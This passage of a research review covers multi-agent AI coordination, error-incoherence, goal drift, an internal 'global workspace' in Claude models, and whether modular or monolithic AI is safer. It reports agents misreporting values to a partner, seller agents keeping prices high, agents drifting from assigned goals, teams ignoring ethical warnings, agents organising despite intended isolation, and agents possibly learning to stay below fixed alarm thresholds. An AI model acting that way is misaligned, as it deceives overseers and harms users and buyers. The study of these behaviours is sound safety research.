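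A coordinator can't always satisfy every agent, even with full control. In another test, agents A, B and C queued for a processor that was cheap for 20 hours. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could move one rival to the front of the queue. A did this for C in four of six runs and never for B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to take turns until the cheap hours ran out, and B couldn't complete its job. Huang and colleagues count this as a harmful monopoly. Under the rules of their test, however, the original queue would have finished no jobs. The three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for a second stage, and running one at the later price would have cost $600 when each agent had only $500. The alliance finished two jobs, which was the most possible, so a coordinator could only have chosen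 which agent lost out.

Sometimes agents coordinate when they should compete. Three seller agents with a cost of 10 per item posted prices for ten rounds, and the lowest price won each sale. Competition should have pushed prices down towards 10, but they rose or stayed high in one run out of five with plain instructions, and in three out of five when the prompts described the sellers as patient and focused on the long term. This didn't happen in any run where the prompts advised the sellers to value long-term returns but didn't give them that personality. With only five runs for each prompt, these differences are uncertain. But a mediator who helped the sellers agree would make the outcome worse for buyers, who have no agent in the conversation.

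Private information also causes problems. In price negotiations, a supplier agent that knew the buyer's maximum captured up to 68% of the available gain. In a simulated search by two drones, one drone could see the value of every location and had to report the values to the other. It reported false values in all eight runs, for 72 of 128 locations. Its instructions put the team's total first and its own score second, and at least some of the false reports served both. In the first round of one run, the two best locations were worth 2 and 1. The informed drone reported the 2 as 0 and the 1 as 2, so its partner chose the location worth 1 and left the better one free. The team still got 3 points, the most it could. A coordinator that watched only the team's score would have missed the false reports, and one that relied on the reports would have had the wrong values.

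Information can also degrade when no agent has a reason to distort it. In one experiment, an engineer agent interpreted a product report, a designer agent turned that interpretation into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished the result. A judging model scored the final text for departures from the original report, and the average scores ranged from 5.7 to 7.3 out of 10 across five products. Most departures were omissions and exaggerations. The handoffs may not be the main cause, because the experiment didn't test an agent writing an advertisement from the full report, and that agent might exaggerate too.

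### Sharing conditional plans

Agents may be able to coordinate without a leader if they exchange more than their decisions. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each agent also share how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a wholesaler might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Neighbouring agents combine these messages to update shared guides, such as a target stock level.

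The researchers compared this with agents that shared only their decisions and reasons. They used Claude 3 Haiku and ran three to five trials of each set-up. In a supply-chain game, total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. All the firms in that game suffer when orders fluctuate, so the result mainly shows better use of information.

The conflict was sharper in a fishing game where twelve companies shared the same waters, and each could earn more now by catching fish that all of them would need later. With conditional plans, the fish stock stayed above a critical level for two seasons longer, but it still collapsed. A company could offer to fish less if the others did, but nothing forced it to do so.

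Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are cooperative and not malicious, and acknowledge that open networks would need protection against false reports. The drone experiment suggests that agents may misreport without any malicious instruction, because their goals reward it. The scheme also makes some decisions centrally. When a group had to agree on the time and price of a film, it ended every round by taking the median of all the agents' values. About 70–75% of the group came to support the result, compared with at most 35% without the scheme.

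### Is a goal in a prompt a real purpose?

All these experiments give agents their goals, usually in a few sentences. If those goals only weakly affect the agents' behaviour, we can learn little from an easy settlement about how agents with firm goals would act.

Sometimes an agent's stated goals strongly influence what it does. The drone's false reports, for example, closely fitted its two stated priorities. In a simulated warehouse, the influence depended on the model. An agent that packed items earned points for each completed task and lost points while idle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took over a slower agent's work in nine runs out of ten, which was a sensible way to raise its score. With GPT-4o mini, the same goal had hardly any effect. The agent never took over the work, and in one case it waited while its score fell to −18.8.

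Other text in the prompt can also override a goal. Huang and colleagues told a team of trading agents to put protecting the user's money ahead of following the user's initial instruction, which was never to sell. As the news got worse, the team kept its shares to the end in four of the six runs with this instruction. A person whose main concern was the money would probably have sold.

A mediator's proposal reaches an agent as text, so its wording may influence the agent's response. The festival agents may have accepted the compromises because these met their communities' needs, or because the mediator summarized them confidently and invited agreement. An experimenter could test this by having the mediator use the same friendly wording to present a plan that violates one agent's central demand, which an agent with a firm purpose should reject.

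The resilience agent on the power grid did hold out in this way, when it refused to let the batteries discharge. It had a separate program to calculate the harm from each concession, so it didn't rely only on a prompt's description of its objective. Giving agents such a tool makes their bargaining a better guide to what a settlement is worth to the people they represent. The settlement still affects those people directly, and a community that considers midday silence sacred may reject a timetable that its agent accepted in the third round.

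## Does a single AI model behave as one agent, and does it stay consistent over long tasks?

In the festival example, a developer could have given all three communities' demands to one model and asked it for a plan, instead of having three agents negotiate. There would have been no messages to misread and no agent to hold out, but the demands would have conflicted just as much. Suppose the developer asked for the plan ten times, and six plans kept midday silent while four kept the noon performance. The choice between silence and the performance in any one plan would then have depended on chance instead of negotiation.

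A single model could also start a long task with one set of priorities and finish it with another. Lee and colleagues proved that almost any network's output can be described as the work of many sub-agents, so describing a model that way doesn't show whether it behaves like many agents. Researchers have instead measured how consistently models behave, and in 2026 some looked inside the models for something like a coordinator.

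### Consistent mistakes and scattered mistakes

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, told these cases apart by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the separate attempts differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model answers the same way every time and 1 if all of the error comes from inconsistency.

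Suppose floods have closed the market and the canal path, so the delivery robot should take route A. A developer asks a model ten times which route to take. If we write answers A, B and C as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the error of one attempt is its squared distance from (1, 0, 0), which is 0 for A and 1² + 1² = 2 for B or C. If the model answers A four times and B and C three times each, the average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the squared bias is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The variance is the remaining 0.66, and the error-incoherence is 0.66/1.2 = 0.55.

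| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B three, C three | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| A nine times, C once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model in the last row is by far the most accurate and also has the highest error-incoherence. This is possible because the measure describes what kind of mistakes a model makes, regardless of how many. Hägele and colleagues used a version based on KL, the measure of distance between distributions that Lee and colleagues also used, for most of their results, but squared distances gave similar patterns.

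Bias only has a meaning where there is a right answer, so the researchers chose tasks that have one:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of science and of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs software and the researchers record which tests its code passes.
- Multiple-choice questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

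They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, with at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there reflects sensitivity to the examples as well as chance. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it varied so much.

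Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may lower the error-incoherence reported for software tasks, because a test that wrongly fails every attempt adds to the model's measured bias.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took. On every task, error-incoherence was higher when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

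This comparison only partly answers the objection. On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. For example, a quick reading of a chemistry problem might lead to A or B, while a detailed calculation could lead to A, B, C or D. Any model's answers would then vary more across longer attempts, even if longer reasoning did not make the model erratic.

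Another result suggests that length is not the cause. Raising the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, whose error-incoherence did not fall. If length alone scattered the answers, a larger budget should have scattered them more. The companies don't publish how these budgets work, though, so a larger budget may also help a model correct itself. Unusually long reasoning may just be a sign that a model is having trouble with a question.

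The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

Larger models still made fewer mistakes overall, but error-incoherence can rise if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if a larger model cuts the squared bias from 0.6 to 0.1 and the variance from 0.4 to 0.2, its error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67 even though its variance has halved.

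The researchers found the same imbalance in a task of their own design. They trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, and the researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But a small network misses the lowest point because it lacks skill, not because it is aiming at another point, so its bias is little evidence about wrong goals. The variance is also of a different kind, because the networks' outputs involved no chance and the researchers compared runs from different starting points instead of repeated attempts.

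Averaging several attempts, known as *ensembling*, reduces error-incoherence. When the researchers averaged up to 32 attempts by o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. In the route example with scattered answers, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and leave the squared bias at 0.54, so the error-incoherence would drop from 0.55 to about 0.11.

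An ensemble needs a rule outside the model to combine the attempts, so it reintroduces a simple form of aggregation. It can't correct a mistake that every attempt shares, and it is hard to use when actions are irreversible. The robot's designer can average ten recommendations at the depot but not ten deliveries, because the robot can deliver each parcel only once.

### Is this coherence in the ordinary sense?

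Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

Critics replied that the measure can't support such a broad conclusion, because error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken program that answers C to every question has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent with one fixed goal can also act differently from one attempt to the next. For example, the courier robot's best strategy when it has to avoid the patrol robot is to toss a coin. The measure also covers only the attempts that researchers see, so a model that behaved well under test and pursued another goal elsewhere could have almost any score.

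After this criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to say that they measure what errors look like, not how often they occur. A model that consistently pursued the wrong outcome on these tasks would show high bias, but on the questions with the longest reasoning, most of the error came from variance. The researchers also warn that a badly chosen training objective would itself produce bias, which could come to make up most of the error as models get better at pursuing what their training rewards.

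The study grew out of a survey about coherence in a broader sense. For *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked four volunteers to list 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions. Five volunteers ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without being told his hypothesis. His instructions explained coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for an entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

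The volunteers disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He suggested that people may mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. The range of behaviour could also matter, because a single goal easily describes a thermostat, which does one thing in one kind of place, but would have to explain thousands of activities in a company.

A system can also become less coherent without becoming less effective. Sohl-Dickstein noted that effectiveness is roughly a system's capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles from 100 to 200 while that share falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness still rises from 80 to 120. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* includes a related objection, that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its environment. People are often inconsistent,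 yet they have reshaped the world far more than any other animal.

### Drift during one long run

Asking a model the same question 30 times shows how much its answers vary between attempts, but not whether its purpose changes during a single task. A delivery robot could take a different route each morning and still complete every delivery, or it could always set out along route A and then abandon the parcel halfway.

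*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for drift by having agents manage investments at a fictional company. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pushed towards the opposite goal without directly instructing it to change. The researchers compared how much of the budget went into stocks that suited the assigned goal with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

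All four models drifted to some extent. With a prompt that stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

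The effect of the stronger prompt makes the high scores harder to interpret. An investment manager who receives many complaints about pollution might reasonably conclude that the employer wants a change. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from reinterpreting vague instructions rather than losing a purpose.

In another test, the system prompt told agents to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards the other. They drifted more when this phase lasted longer. Arike and colleagues found signs that agents became more prone to pattern-matching as the record of the task grew, continuing whatever it showed them doing before.

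Newer models resist outside pressure much better, but they can still drift when they continue from the record of a model that drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation again with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps under pressure, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models showed only small fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before answering mostly drifted further. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal.

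The new model followed its predecessor's example even though it had the original instructions, whereas the later agents in the advertising experiment lacked the original report.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then, without announcing the change, rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

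Some of this drift looks more like poor execution than a change of purpose. After a long temporary phase of buying low-emission stocks, most models correctly stated that their goal was now profit and invested new money to pursue it, but they didn't sell the old stocks. Most of an agent's portfolio could therefore still serve the earlier goal. An agent that kept switching between the two goals would pay fees on each round of trades and gain nothing, as in a money pump.

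The results also vary with the setting. In a simulated emergency department, the researchers told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them towards treating the sickest first. After taking over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely returned to its instructions. This task was simpler, though, and each test used only five runs. Keeping to a goal also isn't always good, since many people would prefer an agent that treated the sickest patients first.

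Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off in long conversations, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. They explain this as a process in which some drift fades at each turn while new drift appears. For example, if a fifth of the existing drift faded each turn and 0.1 was added, drift would settle at 0.5, where the amount fading equals the amount added. If reminders halved the new drift, it would settle at 0.25. A reminder is a weak form of outside control, because something other than the model has to keep track of the original goal.

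### A shared workspace inside the model

A model might also have something inside it that keeps its behaviour coherent. According to *global workspace* theory in neuroscience, many specialised brain processes work separately, and a small amount of information enters a shared space that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

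A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change in the state at a middle layer affects the state at the final layer, which determines the next word. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in the final state / change in the middle state).

J is a large table of numbers because every number in one state can affect every number in the other. Multiplying a middle state by J gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Only about 25 such words are strongly active at once. The researchers call the part of the state that these words describe the *J-space*.

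In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before the model answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then divided the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

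The J-space also carries reasoning that doesn't appear in the output. The researchers had the model work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. "Nine" became active in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

These shared contents influence what the model does as well as what it reports. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" became active in its J-space. Removing the patterns for those words largely reversed the improvement.

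A workspace resembles a noticeboard that many circuits read from and write to. It doesn't have to coordinate them by choosing between competing demands, as the basal ganglia seem to do. Gurnee and colleagues found some competition for room in the J-space, but it's unclear whether this works like the sharp selection that the theory describes in the brain. They also point out that a language model has no clearly separate input processors, and that information in the J-space moves through the layers in one direction rather than in loops.

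The study did find signs of conflict in the workspace. When the researchers wrote the start of a response that went against the model's usual preferences, the word "but" became active. Telling the model to ignore a topic made that topic more active than not mentioning it. These results don't show which part of the model settles a conflict, or whether the conflicting sides have purposes of their own. The method also mainly finds concepts that a single token can express, so it could miss a mechanism for choosing between demands if no single token describes it.

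Anthropic studied its own models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and repeated the key tests on two others. But outside specialists examined the work before its release. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions. The two neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory, so they were well placed to question the comparison with the brain.

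### Several voices in one line of reasoning

Models trained to reason write long passages before they answer, and these can read like a discussion. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with models that had no such training. The reasoning models' text contained a much greater variety of perspectives, with different personalities and kinds of expertise. Inside the networks, the researchers also found more conflict between features linked to those personalities and kinds of expertise. They argue that reasoning models do better partly because they simulate a debate, not only because they compute for longer.

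If so, training a single model doesn't remove disagreement and may even encourage a useful form of it. But the voices in a reasoning passage needn't be sub-agents. One model writes every line of the debate, much as a novelist can write an argument between two characters without having either character's goals. The voices are also working on the same question, so when one finds a mistake in another's answer, they disagree about what is correct rather than about what they are trying to achieve.

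An inner debate could still work like an ensemble, with each voice correcting the others, which should make the model's answers more consistent. Hägele and colleagues counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, which often marks a change of mind. On GPQA this had no clear relation to error-incoherence, and on MMLU the models' mistakes were more scattered where "Wait" was more frequent. Counting one word is a crude way to detect self-correction, and harder questions may have produced both the hesitation and the scattered mistakes.

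A written debate also doesn't show what settles it. The last voice might win because it has the best argument, because it comes last, or because the network already favoured its answer before the debate began. Researchers could use the methods of Gurnee and colleagues to help separate these explanations, by checking which answer is active in the J-space before any voice proposes it and then replacing that answer with another. A puzzle with one right answer would still test only how a model handles conflicting information. To test conflicting purposes, researchers would have to give the model a problem like the festival, where each voice could be right about every fact and still argue for a different plan.

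## Is a modular or a monolithic AI system safer?

A developer who can't see how a single model resolves conflicts among its parts could move the conflicting parts into separate programs and read the messages between them. Many proposals for safer AI take this approach. Critics reply that programs that each pass their tests can still cause harm together. Experiments on the question are rare, and most of the debate rests on reasoning or on analogies with companies and markets.

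### A pool of services

AI safety researchers often pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called *comprehensive AI services*, in which general ability comes from a growing pool of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these systems develop new ones, so the pool could eventually do everything an all-purpose agent could, although no system in it has a goal that spans all those tasks.

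Drexler's worked example is a service for engineering design. One component talks to the client and produces a rough description, and another turns that into a formal specification. The core of the service generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, while a library stores results for reuse. Finished designs must pass a screening before anyone builds them. A client who wants a new delivery robot might see three designs that trade speed against battery life, and choose one. No component has the task of improving itself or steering the world towards some outcome.

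The safety case for modular systems relies on three mechanisms:

| Claimed benefit | Mechanism | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | A part with one task, limited information and limited computing power has little opportunity to pursue anything else | Limits that hold in practice, and tasks that don't need wide knowledge |
| Inspectable messages | People or other programs can check what passes between the parts | Messages that contain everything important, and no hidden channels |
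| Replaceable parts | A developer can test a part alone, reuse it and swap it if it fails | Parts that behave in the full system as they did in the test |

Drexler's argument for testing parts separately is the most specific. Suppose a system includes a component that predicts what people will approve of. On its own, the component has no wider goal that would give it a reason to deceive a tester, but an agent with goals might use the same ability to tell testers what they want to hear. The argument is theoretical, though it draws on long experience in ordinary engineering, where NIST advises splitting a plant into modules to help contain faults.

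Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help malicious people or make it easier to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. He also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Dividing up the work of one agent

A designer can apply the same idea inside an agent. To act effectively, an agent needs a goal, an awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to carry out a plan. One person usually supplies all four, but separate systems can supply them too. A company with delivery robots could divide them in several ways:

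- **Adviser:** a dispatcher describes the streets and the priorities, a program suggests routes, and the dispatcher sends the robot.
- **Informed adviser:** the program also monitors the streets, much as a doctor examines a patient before recommending treatment. The dispatcher still chooses and acts.
- **Tool with some judgement:** the dispatcher picks the route, and the robot works out how to get round a parked van.
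- **Representative:** the program observes, plans and acts, and the dispatcher supplies only the goal. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient according to the patient's known wishes has a similar role.

The last design is close to an ordinary autonomous agent. The others leave more to a person, and the two advisers have no goal of their own if all goes well. A planner without a goal would have nothing to gain from a bad plan. People can plan for a goal they don't hold, as when a locksmith works out how a burglar would get in. But this is only an analogy, and training a program to make effective plans might give it aims that nobody intended. Its developer could also plant aims in it.

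An adviser can still influence the world through the person it advises, and Drexler argues that the risk depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose plan P is worth 10 if the dispatcher follows it, which happens half the time. Plan Q is worth 8, but the program can describe it so persuasively that the dispatcher follows it 90% of the time. If training rewards results, the program scores higher by recommending Q, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for P. If training instead rewards the result *assuming that the dispatcher follows the advice*, the program scores higher by recommending P, and persuasion gains it nothing. However, Drexler expects competition to favour manipulative advisers if developers measure success by demand.

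### Why the parts may merge

These benefits last only as long as developers keep the parts separate. Messages between parts take time and can leave out details. The parts' jobs also depend on one another. For example, a robot may have to plan a detour to find out whether the market is crowded, so its awareness of the situation depends on its planning and its goal. Parts trained together can adapt to each other and may work better than parts built separately.

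*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler neglected *foundation models*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. His report left the impression that developers would train a new model for each task in the economy. If the same model can translate, plan and write code, a "service" may be little more than that model with a particular prompt. The prompt narrows the model's task without reducing its knowledge or abilities.

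The need for speed also favours merging, at least for some decisions. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give AI direct control of missile guidance and financial trading, where a delay can mean losing. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that could make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. He may underestimate demand from people who want an agent to earn money for them without supervision, since a set of services they have to direct would be a poor substitute.

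All of this reasoning is about incentives, and it doesn't show how often developers merge parts or how much performance they gain by doing so.

### General ability without a general agent

Cost could instead keep the parts separate. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will keep using cheaper, specialized models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, might then appear first in a network of agents that individually lack it. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

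In their example, an orchestrator assembles a financial report from the work of specialist agents, a setup much like the team in the finance tests by Kim and colleagues. The orchestrator may not be essential, because agents could also find one another and buy or borrow the skills they lack.

Patchwork AGI is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, measured by the length of task the model completes half the time. The more one model can do alone, the less likely general ability is to appear first in a network.

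However, a single general model would still interact with other agents, so verifying that each agent is safe would still not assure the safety of the whole system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this gap.

Patchwork AGI would also be harder to notice. A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but a network might become more capable gradually, or suddenly when somebody adds a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for tight clusters in the agents' communication records. They also recommend keeping alarm thresholds hidden and changing them, because agents might learn to stay just below a fixed one.

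A network may also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Tomašev and colleagues compare such networks to companies, which can have aims that their employees don't share. This is an analogy, but a group can at least do what every member opposes. Suppose three agents control a company's payments, and each would approve a payment only if the supplier is genuine, the price is fair and the budget covers it. The first agent doubts the supplier, the second the price and the third the budget, so all three would refuse. But if the system takes a majority vote on each condition, each passes by two votes to one, and the system pays.

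Drexler also warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and called for research into when this happens. The seller agents that kept prices high provide some experimental evidence that harmful group behaviour can arise without a central plan, although each agent was seeking a profit.

Many networks won't have the boundaries that a careful designer would give them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and sealed economies from open ones. In a spontaneous and fully open economy, AI agents would take part in the human economy. Planned boundaries can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had organised themselves in July 2026 without an assigned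 coordinator.

### Teams that behaved worse than a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, ran a direct experiment. They gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents built software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients should receive treatment for sepsis.

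Every result got a business score and an ethics score. A proposal's ethics score measured how well it followed principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A program's ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks remained after the researchers removed the refusals. In blind ratings of 74 proposals, people gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' work 0.72.

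The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager agent split up a task, constraints that it didn't write into the subtasks tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned only web searches or financial projections did not. The concerns also failed to spread, as other agents ignored the emails that raised them and then stopped writing to the senders. In one software run, an agent whose own algorithm was more balanced still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

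This weakens the case for two of the claimed benefits, narrow scope and readable messages. Narrow scope removed a safeguard, because agents that saw only part of the problem could not see the harm. The messages were readable, but no agent acted on the warnings in them. A person monitoring the emails might have stepped in, so readable messages help only if someone with the time and authority to respond is reading them.

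A newer model, Opus 4.5, changed the picture. The table shows the average difference between the team's score and the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

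Where the ethics gap nearly closed, the teams' business advantage nearly vanished too, leaving little reason to use a team. On news recommendations, both arrangements became more cautious with Opus 4.5, but the gap stayed the same. The two OpenAI models in the study showed a gap in only some scenarios. One scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and the other had trouble following the team's procedures.

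Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business and ethics conflict, so their results show that a team can behave worse than a single agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. All five models date from 2025. The teams consisted of general-purpose agents that shared a business goal, whereas Drexler proposed narrow services that are tested individually. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the teams developers build now than about Drexler's design.

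### When every part runs the same model

Modular systems can use some parts to check others, but the checks are much less effective if all the parts make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot. At least 5% of faults will then get past all three, about 50 times as many as if the mistakes were independent.

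Drexler says that independent checks depend on diversity among the systems doing the checking. But he expects developers to pool what their agents learn. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to one training centre, it accumulates a thousand times as fast as it would from one car, and the cost of training is spread across all of them. The cars may then all make the same errors. Using different models would reduce this risk, but the developer would lose some of the savings from pooling.

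Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. That helps when the agents have to cooperate, but it is a drawback when one is supposed to catch another's misconduct. Their plan for governing agent networks uses several layers of protection, and they expect it to be robust only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

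The evidence on copies is incomplete. Cognition's reports that one copy of Devin finds bugs in another's code suggest that copies don't share every blind spot, at least when the reviewer starts with a clean record. Shen and colleagues compared a single agent only with teams that each ran on one model, so their study can't show whether a team of different models would have done better. A monolithic system also relies on one model, so shared flaws are no reason to prefer it. But because of those flaws, adding copies may improve safety less than the number of reviewers suggests.

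### Who is responsible for the result?

If one company's model causes harm, investigators at least know which system to examine and who built it. In a network, one company's agent might supply a wrong figure, a second company's might build a plan on it, and a third's might carry the plan out. Tomašev and colleagues call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the "problem of many hands". Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may also make each agent act as if ethics were somebody else's job, although they infer this from transcripts and did not test it separately.

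Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and keeping a tamper-proof record of its actions. They cite company law as a precedent, because a firm can be held liable without working out each employee's share of the blame. The analogy works best for a stable group with a known owner. When agents form a group for one task and then disperse, nothing obviously corresponds to the firm.

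Checks also use computing power and slow agents down, so an agent that runs them may lose business to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but customers would have to trust the certificates and be willing to pay more for safety.

A monolithic system makes it easier to identify the company responsible for a decision, but not necessarily the reason for it. Work on Claude's shared workspace showed that researchers can read part of what happens inside a model, but those methods still miss a great deal.

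### One coordinator or several?

A modular system can still have one coordinator, which gives people a single place to inspect a plan, correct a purpose or stop the work. Without one, an overseer who wants to halt a task has to find every subtask that the agents have passed on. A coordinator could also attach the same safety rule to every assignment, which might keep constraints from getting lost as they did in the work of Shen and colleagues. But their results don't show that central control helps by itself. Across 90 randomly generated consulting teams, structure made little difference, and hierarchical teams and those built around a hub scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. Some of the constraints also disappeared when the manager split up the task.

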